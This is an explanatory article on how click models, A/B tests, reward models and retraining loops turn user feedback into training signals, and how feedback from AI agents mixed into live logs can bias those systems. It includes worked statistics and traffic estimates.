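# User feedback from live products when many of the users are AI agents

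## How products turn user behaviour into training signals

User feedback is the record of what people do and say inside a product, such as the search results they click, the films they rate, the shoes they buy and the chatbot answers they prefer. Companies that run websites, apps and AI models collect enormous numbers of these records and use them to decide what to show next, to check whether a change to the product helped and, increasingly, to train AI models.

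Some users of live products are now agent users, which are AI systems that browse, click, buy, vote or rate as a person would. A delegated agent is an agent user that carries out a task a particular person gave it, such as finding a cheap flight. Agent users' activity can appear in the same logs as people's, in proportions that are hard to determine, so a company reading those logs can no longer assume that a click on a pair of shoes came from a person looking at shoes.

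Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a vote. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement, such as a click, a purchase, time spent on a page or an edit that the user keeps. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off between them. Implicit feedback is plentiful because the company only has to observe users, but it is a weaker sign of what they like. Confirmed buyers on Amazon leave many one-star and two-star reviews, so even a purchase mostly shows what a person expected to like. People usually rate an item after trying it, but the company has to interrupt them to get the rating.

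### From a click to a ranking

Suppose someone types "waterproof jacket" into a shop's search box and clicks the fourth result. The shop logs the query, the item, its position and the click. It wants to know whether the jacket suits the query, but the click alone isn't enough to tell, because people mostly notice and click results at the top of the list. To account for this, the shop can use a click model, a statistical model that infers how relevant an item is from clicks, allowing for where the item appeared.

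The best-known version is the position-based click model. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define it as a product of two probabilities:

chance of a click = chance that the user examines the position × chance that the user finds the item relevant

The chance that a user examines an item depends only on the item's position. The chance that the item is relevant depends only on the item and its context, which is the search query or, in a recommendation feed, the user and the page.

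Suppose users look at the top result 80% of the time and the fourth result 20% of the time. A mediocre jacket is in the top position, and 10% of the people who look at it find it relevant and click, so it gets clicks on 8% of its displays. A better jacket is in fourth position, and 30% of the people who look at it click, so it gets clicks on only 6%. Raw click counts therefore rank the worse jacket higher. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual correction, which is to divide each click by the probability that a user looks at that position. A click in the top position then counts as 1.25 clicks, and a click in fourth position counts as five. Per hundred displays, the corrected totals are 10 for the mediocre jacket and 30 for the better one.

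Engineers cannot observe examination or relevance directly, so they either shuffle results for some users to measure the effect of position or fit both factors to the log at once. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that many combinations of values can explain the same clicks equally well. For example, doubling every examination probability and halving every relevance value leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. Other click models describe user behaviour differently. In the cascade model, the user scans from the top, clicks the first attractive result and stops. This is one of several models in *CLAX* (2025), a software toolkit for click models.

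All of these describe how people read a page. An agent that takes in the whole results page at once doesn't tend to overlook the fourth result, but if it clicks there, the correction still multiplies that click by five. This is deduced from the formula, not measured, but it suggests that a correction built around human habits can magnify an agent's click.

The system then uses the relevance estimates to rank items. The better jacket moves up, more people see it, and their clicks become the next batch of data. Adomavicius and colleagues describe this loop as a source of bias in its own right, since the system only learns about items it shows, and a missing click may mean that the user never saw the item.

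### From a thumbs-up to an A/B test

Chatbots collect feedback too, and Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it uses that feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

When a user reacts to a message with a thumbs-up, the company can pair that reaction with the conversation that led to it. Meta's engineers trained a classifier on such records to estimate the probability that a user will give a candidate reply a thumbs-up, given the conversation so far. A second classifier uses implicit feedback, estimating the probability that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. These classifiers let the team score replies that no user had seen. In a procedure known as rejection sampling, the team generated several replies to each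 prompt taken from live traffic, scored them, kept the best one if it cleared a threshold, and trained the next version of the chatbot on the replies it had kept.

The team used thumbs-ups only as a secondary signal. The main score came from a model trained on comparisons by paid, trained annotators, because the team found live user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. The team also decided against optimising the chatbot directly on predicted thumbs-ups.

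Before a new version replaces an old one, it goes through an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users. Meta's team typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, then compared the two groups' engagement breadth and depth over a week. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active at all, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who showed any. The lift is the percentage by which the new model's average exceeds the old one's. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch beat the baseline, the best of them by 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

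Random assignment makes these numbers credible because, on average, the two groups differ only in the model they talk to. If agents held a fifth of the accounts in each group, the test would still be a fair comparison, but the lift would be an average over people and software, and a change that raised the metric only among agents could pass.

### From a pairwise vote to a reward model

The third path starts when a user compares two answers. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed AI models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the leaderboard.

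To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each AI model gets one number. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of about 0.4 gives A a 60% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the difference between the scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

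Because score gaps add up, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, the formula gives A 9-to-4 odds of beating C, or a 69% chance, even if A and C never meet. This is convenient for a site with hundreds of models, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists three conditions it depends on: the comparisons must come from unbiased sampling, preferences must be transitive in the way just described, and some chain of match-ups must link every model to every other. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that Arena first used Elo ratings, as in chess, and switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates.

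*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a single score per model describes 1.8 million real votes. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are a large and a small version of the same Meta model. Their results against shared opponents imply that the large one should win 60.3% of their direct contests, excluding ties, but it won 64.7% of 7,797. The researchers attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details where they differ, which makes the better copy win more often than its overall score suggests. Across the whole data set, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, measured in log-odds, as the scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard. A single score per model is therefore sound enough for ranking, but less reliable for the exact odds between close relatives, which a company looks at when it compares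 a new version with the old one.

The votes affect more than the leaderboard. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a public score. Under the same policy, when Arena tests unreleased models, it shares conversation data with the companies that make them to help them improve those models. LMArena also told its users in a message that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. This is the company's own account of its influence, but the data-sharing policy makes it plausible.

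The same formula sits inside most reward models. A reward model is a model trained on feedback to predict how much users will like an output, and developers then use it to train another model. Its raw material is preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a rater preferred. Bradley–Terry now applies to single answers: the reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it so that the preferred answer scores higher. The penalty for each pair is

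loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The correction in the second case is about seven times as strong. Votes that contradict what the reward model has learned therefore produce the strongest corrections, whether they come from a person with unusual taste or from a script.

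Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that uses these signals. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This last step alone would push the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers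 has moved from the original's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Lambert reports that professional workforces currently produce the preference data sets for the most popular language models, with consumer use as a further source. Developers also have AI models judge answers, and Lambert notes that in academic work these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones. Those developers know which preferences came from a model, but when agents use a live product, their feedback isn't marked as coming from a machine.

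### The assumption underneath

Ranking systems, A/B tests and reward models use different mathematics but share an assumption, which *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) states as "observed behavior reveals intent". Under this assumption, a click means that someone was interested, and a vote for one of two answers means that someone liked it better.

People's clicks and ratings have never been a fully accurate record of their preferences. Clicks depend partly on an item's position, as described above. Ratings can also be swayed. Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating that users saw, and the ratings users gave after consuming the item moved in the same direction. Still, these signals came from people with some preferences of their own, and researchers could study people's habits and correct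 for them. When the user is an agent, its behaviour may reflect a person's preferences only indirectly, or there may be no person behind it.

### Whose preference the record carries

"Non-human traffic" lumps together activity with very different relations to what anybody wants. It helps to separate four cases.

A person might ask a delegated agent for a waterproof jacket under $100. The agent searches, opens six product pages and buys a jacket. The purchase reflects the person's preferences only as far as the instruction specified them. If four jackets met the description, the agent chose among them, and the record shows a customer preferring a brand they may never have heard of. How much the record reflects the person's preferences therefore depends on the instruction. Zerhoudi and colleagues find that instructions to agents that post on a social network range from vague guidance such as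 "be helpful" to the exact text, place and time of a post.

An agent that runs on a schedule follows an instruction that someone gave once, perhaps months ago. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Shashwat Jain, a software engineer at Amazon, describes a hypothetical case in which agents that monitor prices for customers raise a shop's product views and "add to cart" counts, and the retail team mistakes this for growing demand. A customer's interest is behind this activity, but the agent's schedule determines how much of it is recorded. An agent that checks one jacket every night adds thirty views a month for one customer, and keeps adding them after that customer has bought a different jacket.

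Feedback from a bot built to manipulate reflects the outcome its funder wants. Someone who rigs votes on Arena, for example, wants a certain model to rise and may not care which answer is better. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) already bans similar commercial practices, including buying and selling fake reviews and fake indicators of social media influence.

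Some customers who have used a product let an AI write their review. If a customer picks four stars and asks a chatbot for the wording, the rating is her own, but any praise for the stitching may not reflect her view. If she asks the chatbot to choose the stars too, the rating is a model's guess at her opinion. The law does not clearly settle how to treat such reviews. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) defines the offence by whether a review misrepresents the reviewer's experience or use of the product, and FTC staff have added that the rule does not cover someone who only misstates an opinion. *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, finds it unclear how the rule applies to AI-generated reviews based on real customers' feedback.

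The four can look identical in a log. Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that better detectors alone would not solve this, because a private instruction from an operator could have produced any action an agent takes on its own, so a single record cannot show who decided. They allow exceptions, such as an agent that responds to breaking news faster than a person could have typed the instruction.

Online businesses have dealt with fake activity for decades. In click fraud, software clicks on adverts to run up a rival's bill or to collect a payment. In review fraud, people or scripts praise products they have never used. Some automation was harmless, such as the crawlers that build search indexes, but crawlers do not shop or vote. So once a company had worked out that no person was behind a click or a purchase, it could usually discard the record. That rule fails for delegated agents, because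 many of them act for real customers. If an agent buys a jacket with a customer's money, a shop that deletes the purchase as fraud deletes a real sale. If the shop blocks the agent, it loses the sale; Jain similarly warns, as an opinion and without data, that blanket blocking can hurt users. If the agent opened six product pages before buying, those views are harder to classify, because the agent was acting for a real customer but no person looked at the pages.

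## What theory says about mixing agent and human feedback

A company that cannot tell which of its feedback records come from agents can still work out how those records distort its totals. The distortion depends on how differently agents and people behave and on the agent share, e, which is the fraction of feedback records that come from agents.

### Bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose a site asks its users to choose between answers A and B. The rate at which A wins is a weighted average:

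observed rate = (1 − e) × human rate + e × agent rate

Suppose people choose A over B 55% of the time and agents choose A 30% of the time. If agents cast 10% of the votes, A wins 52.5% of the time. If they cast 20%, people contribute 44 percentage points to A's share and agents contribute 6, so A and B tie. Above 20%, B wins more often, and the site's operators conclude that their users prefer B although most people prefer A.

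More votes do not fix this. With an agent share of 30%, a site that collects 1,000 votes measures about 47.5%, give or take 3 points. With a million votes, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the estimate is still centred on 47.5%, not 55%.

The size of the error is e times the gap between the agent rate and the human rate, so agents that choose A as often as people do leave the average unchanged, however many there are. In a close contest, though, a few agents can change the result. If people preferred A only 51% of the time, an agent share just under 5% would produce a tie.

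Econometricians have a name for the 20% in the example. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition, in 1995, of a breakdown point, which in its general form is the largest amount of contamination at which a given conclusion still holds. A company can calculate its own breakdown point only if it knows how people and agents vote separately, and a mixed log does not contain that. If all it knows is the agent share, it can still set limits. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on survey design, gives them:

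lowest possible human rate = (observed rate − e) / (1 − e)

highest possible human rate = observed rate / (1 − e)

With an observed rate of 50% and an agent share of 20%, the human rate is between 37.5%, if every agent chose A, and 62.5%, if none did. This range doesn't depend on the number of votes, so the company can narrow it only by learning something about the agents or the people, for example from a verified-human sample.

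Reward models complicate matters because they learn from many comparisons at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples, such as a rater's income, are about people, but whether the rater is a person or an agent also fits the definition. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others.

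Agents can therefore reverse the order of A and B even if they agree with people about that pair. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 65% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A ranks first. Now suppose agents cast 20% of the votes and vote exactly as people do, except that they always prefer B to C. B's win rate against C rises to 76%, its average rises to 60.5%, and the reward model ranks B above A. An engineer who checked only the votes on A against B would see no difference between agents and people.

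### Correlated votes

Agents also make results look more certain than they are. Statistical margins of error usually assume that each vote is independent, but agents built on the same model share its habits and tend to repeat one another. Survey statisticians correct for repetition of this kind with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between any two of them. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

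effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 2,000 agent votes with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 200.9, so they carry about as much information as 10 independent votes. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. An analyst who treated the 2,000 votes as independent would report a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 31.

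Mixing such votes with human ones can be worse than discarding them. A sample of 8,000 independent human votes has a margin of error of about 1 point. By the same arithmetic, adding the 2,000 agent votes makes the total of 10,000 only as precise as about 244 independent votes, with a margin of about 6 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the agents' shared leaning, which a software update could change for all of them overnight. If an update raised the agents' rate of choosing A from 30% to 60%, the site's overall rate would rise by 6 points even if no person changed their mind.

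The size of r for agents on live products is an open question. The closest evidence comes from panels of AI judges, which are language models that developers use to grade or compare outputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and 100 people had labelled each pair. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), several panels chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. All three papers apply the formula above to the judges' errors.

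| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators are not fully independent either, but they are closer to it, and Kohli's effective figure for them on the same data is 5.8.

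Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that the three most accurate judges in the table, each from a different company, all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their experiment does not identify the cause. If the pattern holds for agents, better agents might be more alike, even if different companies sell them.

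Hossain and colleagues also measured how often this leads to false certainty. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one group of answers was better than another. In 28% of the draws from one data set, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference while a test that allowed for the repetition did not.

These correlations are for errors on questions that have a reference answer, with every judge grading the same items. Agents shopping for different people have different instructions, which should make their purchases less alike. The correlation is probably higher for choices the instructions leave open, such as the brand. Even a low correlation matters when there are many votes. At a correlation of 0.01, 2,000 votes carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

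### Missing human reactions

When a customer has an agent shop for her, the shop records the agent's behavior instead of hers. It no longer sees her scroll past a jacket she finds ugly or linger over one she can't afford. Some later signals, such as a return or a star rating, can still come from her.

Deleting every agent record would remove the bias that mixing causes, but it would not recover the reactions of customers who delegate their shopping to agents. The shop would be left with feedback from people who do not delegate, and they may want different things. Who delegates has not yet been measured, but busy people and people who dislike shopping seem likely to do so first.

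Suppose 30% of a shop's customers are busy commuters, and 80% of them prefer a light jacket to a warm one. Among the other customers, 40% prefer the light one, so 52% of all customers prefer it. Then half of the commuters start using agents, and the shop correctly identifies and deletes every agent record. Among the customers still in the data, only 47% prefer the light jacket. The warm jacket now appears more popular, although nobody's taste has changed and the commuters who use agents still have to wear the jackets.

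Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar skew in a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and rate other content above information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on this feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal. The skew in this example comes from who the customers are, but delegation could produce the same skew among customers who were once a balanced group.

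*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data, distinguishes contaminated data from corrupted data. In contaminated data, the errors are unrelated to the true values in the population of interest, roughly as when a bot adds random votes to a poll. In corrupted data, the errors may be related to the true values, as when an agent's choice replaces that of a person with particular tastes. With an observed rate of 50% and an agent share of 20%, the formulas in *Skip sequencing* put the true rate between 37.5% and 62.5% for contaminated data and between 30% and 70% for corrupted data. The second range is wider because the company also wants to know the views of the people whose choices were replaced, and those views could be anything.

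The same problem affects A/B tests. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives limits on the true effect in a two-group experiment with yes-or-no outcomes when some outcomes are unusable. The range between those limits is as wide as the two groups' unusable shares added together. Suppose a company discards a fifth of the outcomes in each group because they come from agents. Among the remaining people, 60% are satisfied with the new version and 50% with the old one. Across all customers, including those who delegated to agents, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 28. These extremes assume that all the missing people in a group feel the same way. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the company would need evidence about the people who delegated to show that.

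### Did the agent or its owner decide?

Even when a company knows that a record came from an agent, it often cannot tell whether the agent or its owner made the choice, as in the jacket example earlier. In March 2026, Zerhoudi and colleagues stated this problem as a formal conjecture about posts on Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an agent. An outside analyst can see each post's text, time, community, votes and replies. According to the conjecture, these observations cannot determine whether the agent produced an individual post on its own or a person directed it, provided that owners were free to give any private instructions before the observations began. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind could not determine it. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the conjecture applies wherever people can instruct agents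 in private.

The argument is that for any post an agent wrote on its own, its owner could have told it to write about that topic, in that community's style, at around that time, and the result would have looked the same. Both values of z therefore fit everything the analyst can see. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that an analyst who cannot tell full autonomy from dictation cannot make finer distinctions either.

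This shows only that both values of z are possible, not that they are equally likely. An owner could have dictated a dull two-word reply to be sent at 3:07 a.m., but few owners would. An analyst who knew how owners usually behave could estimate the odds but could not be certain about an individual case.

The exception mentioned earlier, for very fast reactions to unforeseen events, works in one direction only. If an agent comments on an earthquake within seconds, the comment is more likely to be its own, because the owner had no time to dictate it after the event. A slower comment could come from either the agent or its owner. Even the fast comment might follow an instruction the owner gave weeks earlier to comment on every earthquake.

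An analyst can learn more from a series of an account's posts than from a single post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) measures how regularly each account posts, using the coefficient of variation (the spread of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap). It treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of an automatic schedule and a value above 1.0 as a sign that a person is stepping in. An owner who knew about the test could tell an agent to post at irregular times. The method does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns single posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves report that groups of accounts differ measurably even though single posts cannot be classified. They also acknowledge that a platform could resolve part of the problem by disclosing agents' instructions.

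The conjecture concerns whether an agent acted on its own or on private instructions. It does not claim that nobody can detect agents. On Moltbook, whether a user was an agent was known from the start.

### Retraining on the outputs that users select

All of these errors arise in a single reading of a log. They can grow if a company trains a model on the outputs that users selected, lets users select from the new model's outputs, and trains again. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. Its motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public data set of the enlarged images is available for training later models. Meta's rejection sampling, described earlier, is similar, except that trained scoring models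 pick the outputs.

The theory makes four assumptions:

- In each round the model generates K independent candidates.
- A user picks one of them with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much users like output x. (The e in this expression is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the agent share.) With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The scores stay fixed from round to round and have an upper limit.
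- The next model reproduces the distribution of the picked outputs perfectly.

When K is large, each round changes the probability of an output as follows:

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

Outputs that score above the average become more common and the rest become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round until it reaches its maximum and that its variance falls to zero, so the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs. They also show that t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with the penalty weight β set to 1/t, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model.

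Even when all the users are human, a slight preference is enough to start this. Suppose the model can give only two answers, A and B, and starts by giving each half the time. If people prefer A 55% of the time, the model gives A 88% of the time after 10 rounds and 98% after 20.

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500 for retraining, with an image classifier standing in for the user. When the classifier favoured images that looked like airplanes, the model's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run the classifier favoured any image it could classify with confidence. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Agents could have a similar effect through unintended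 habits, such as a preference for a certain layout.

Adding data from a fixed outside source in every round restrains the loop. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of this reference data if user-selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates (less than a quarter for four candidates). In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) find the same threshold when users have different tastes. They prove that below this threshold the loop settles on a single outcome, and that small changes in users' scores move that outcome only slightly. Without reference data, that stability disappears, and a small group of agents might be able to change which output wins.

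*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to the case of mixed users. It assumes that a fraction of the users select outputs according to a different score. The paper describes these users as people hired by a rival company to sabotage the model, but its equations contain no term for motive, so they could equally be agents with their own preferences. The outcome depends on the covariance between the two scores, that is, whether outputs that one group likes tend to be outputs that the other group likes. The model still converges on what people like most if the covariance is positive, but it is no longer guaranteed to do so if the covariance is negative, and people's average satisfaction may then fluctuate or fall.

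In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, the simulated users liked airplanes most and trucks least. When they reversed a random 20% of the preference labels, the model still produced a fair share of the favourite classes, although results varied between runs. When they chose which 20% to reverse to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mainly the least popular classes. Mixing in real images pulled the output back towards its original variety, but not towards what users preferred. The effect of votes from agents with ordinary habits would probably fall between the two cases, since those votes are neither random nor designed to do harm.

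Applying Wei and Zhang's update rule to the earlier example shows how the loop magnifies the effect of mixing feedback. People again choose A 55% of the time and agents 30% of the time. The model can give only A or B, K is large, and there is no reference data. The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured.

| Agent share | A's share of votes in one comparison | A's share of the model's answers after many rounds |
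|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 15% | 51.3% | 81% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 48.8% | 19% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 0% |

At agent shares up to 12%, the agents don't affect the final result, and the model ends up giving only answer A, the one most people prefer. At 28% and above, it gives only the other answer. Between those points, each extra percentage point of agents lowers A's share of the model's answers by about six points. A company that looked only at the votes would see them move by a few points over the whole range.

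The outcome is different when the two groups want completely different things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study two groups of selectors, neither described as agents. They prove that if each group's favourite outputs hardly appeal to the other, the model's output eventually divides roughly in proportion to the groups' sizes. With an agent share of 30%, about 30% of the output would suit agents and the rest would suit people. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, however, unequal groups made the output drift towards the larger group's taste. A measure of variety across the ten classes was 1.10 with two equal groups but 0.04 with a 30–70 split, where zero means the model generates a single class. This drift would benefit people while they were the majority of users and harm them if agents outnumbered them.

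These models treat people's tastes as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes move towards whatever the generative model currently produces. Without reference data, any output with a large enough head start can take over permanently, because the model produces more of it and users come to like it more. Enough reference data removes the effect of the starting point. If agents supplied much of the early feedback on a new product, they could give some outputs this head start, and later feedback from real people would appear to confirm the agents' choice.

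## How much activity comes from agents, and how advertising counts it

The calculations in the previous section depend on the agent share. The closest published figures come from companies that monitor web traffic. They range from about 2% to nearly 58%, mostly because the companies count different things.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, gives the highest figure for bot traffic. By its count, bots overtook people in June 2026 and now make 57.5% of requests for web pages (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Thales, a French security company, puts bots at 53% and says they overtook people in 2023. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic because no single provider sees the whole web.

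Most of these bots are not agent users. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, says that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but its figure covers all non-human traffic. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 collected training data for AI models, and more than 36% came from crawlers that combine training with search or agent use. These crawlers inflate a site's page-view counts but leave no purchases, votes or ratings.

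HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, counts agents separately. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) reports that traffic from AI systems that navigate and act on websites grew 7,851% in 2025, a roughly eighty-fold increase from almost nothing. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, puts agents at about 2% of the online traffic the company observed and machines of all kinds at about 50%. As worded, the 2% is a share of all traffic. If Solomon meant 2% of automated traffic only, agents would make up about 1% of the total. Edwards also gives a figure of 2.3%, but it measures something different, the share of agents' activity that takes place on checkout pages.

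Solomon's two figures imply that, of every 100 units of page traffic, about 50 come from people, 2 from agents and 48 from other software. If a company removes the traffic from other software, agents account for just under 4% of the rest. In the earlier comparison of answers A and B, a 4% agent share would lower A's overall rate by only one point. But 4% is an average across HUMAN's customers, and the share on any one site could be much higher or lower.

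### Requests, visits and people

A request is a message that a browser or other program sends to a server to get something, such as a page, and one person can cause many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, a summary of a podcast discussion of the Cloudflare figure, AI research engineer Sandi Besen estimates that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that scrapers and search indexers have long outnumbered people online, and that the count misses some human reading because Google serves stored copies of pages.

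A hypothetical day at an online shop shows how much the choice of unit matters. Ninety customers browse for themselves and open 10 pages each. Ten customers send agents, which open 40 pages each. A crawler copies 1,500 pages. Half the customers in each group buy something, and ten of the hundred customers later rate their purchases themselves.

| What the shop counts | From people | From agents | From the crawler | Agents' share |
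|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page requests | 900 | 400 | 1,500 | 14% |
| Page requests without the crawler | 900 | 400 | 0 | 31% |
| Visits | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Purchases | 45 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| Star ratings | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Bots make 68% of this shop's page requests, even though every purchase was for a human customer. The agent share also depends on the signal. A ranking system that learns from page views would take 31% of its data from agents, while one that learns from purchases would take 10%. A company therefore has to estimate the agent share separately for each signal it uses, rather than rely on a figure for web traffic as a whole.

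Agents that do not identify themselves lower the published counts. Osmonbekov explains that bot detection catches software that declares itself or matches a known pattern, but routinely misses browsers that imitate human behaviour. Seer Interactive, a digital marketing firm, has warned its clients that such browsers can inflate engagement and distort the apparent length of visits. Detectors also flag real people as bots, so a count of detected agents is not strictly a minimum.

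The companies that publish these counts also sell products for controlling agents and crawlers. HUMAN ends its traffic reports by inviting readers to book a demonstration of its product for controlling agents, and Cloudflare sells tools that let publishers block AI crawlers. Both companies therefore have a reason to emphasise a rise of 7,851% over a share of 2%, though that doesn't show their counts are wrong. Retailers describe agent traffic as small. Customer Experience Dive quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that search engines account for a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic and third-party agents for a very small subset of that. But referrals are visits that arrive from another service, so this figure may leave out an agent that a customer starts inside Amazon's own store.

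### Where agents go

HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly breakdown of the agents the company detects on its customers' sites, reports that agent traffic fell by 3.8% in July after rising by 14.8% in June. Media and publishing sites received 43.5% of July's agent traffic, online shops 42.0% and travel sites 13.4%. All other sectors together received about 1%, including 0.03% for education. These shares partly reflect who buys HUMAN's services, but they suggest that an average across the web understates the agent share at shops and news sites and overstates it almost everywhere else.

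On these sites, agents mostly read. Product listings, articles and searches accounted for 76% of their activity, login pages for 7%, account pages for 6.4% and checkout or payment pages for 2.6%. HUMAN's method records only which page an agent reached, so the checkout activity that Edwards describes as autonomous transactions may include visits that didn't end in a purchase. HUMAN has no separate category for reviews, ratings or votes, though some may fall under "content engagement", which made up 4% of activity. These counts therefore give much more reason for concern about clicks and product views than about votes.

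Four products generated about 93% of this traffic: Perplexity's Comet browser (47.1%), Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome (24%), OpenAI's Atlas browser (15.5%) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (6.1%). Many agents therefore probably behave alike, and Perplexity could change the behaviour of almost half of all detected agents with one update. OpenAI had already announced that it would retire Atlas in August, so a shop's product views might soon have shifted for a reason unrelated to its products or its customers' tastes.

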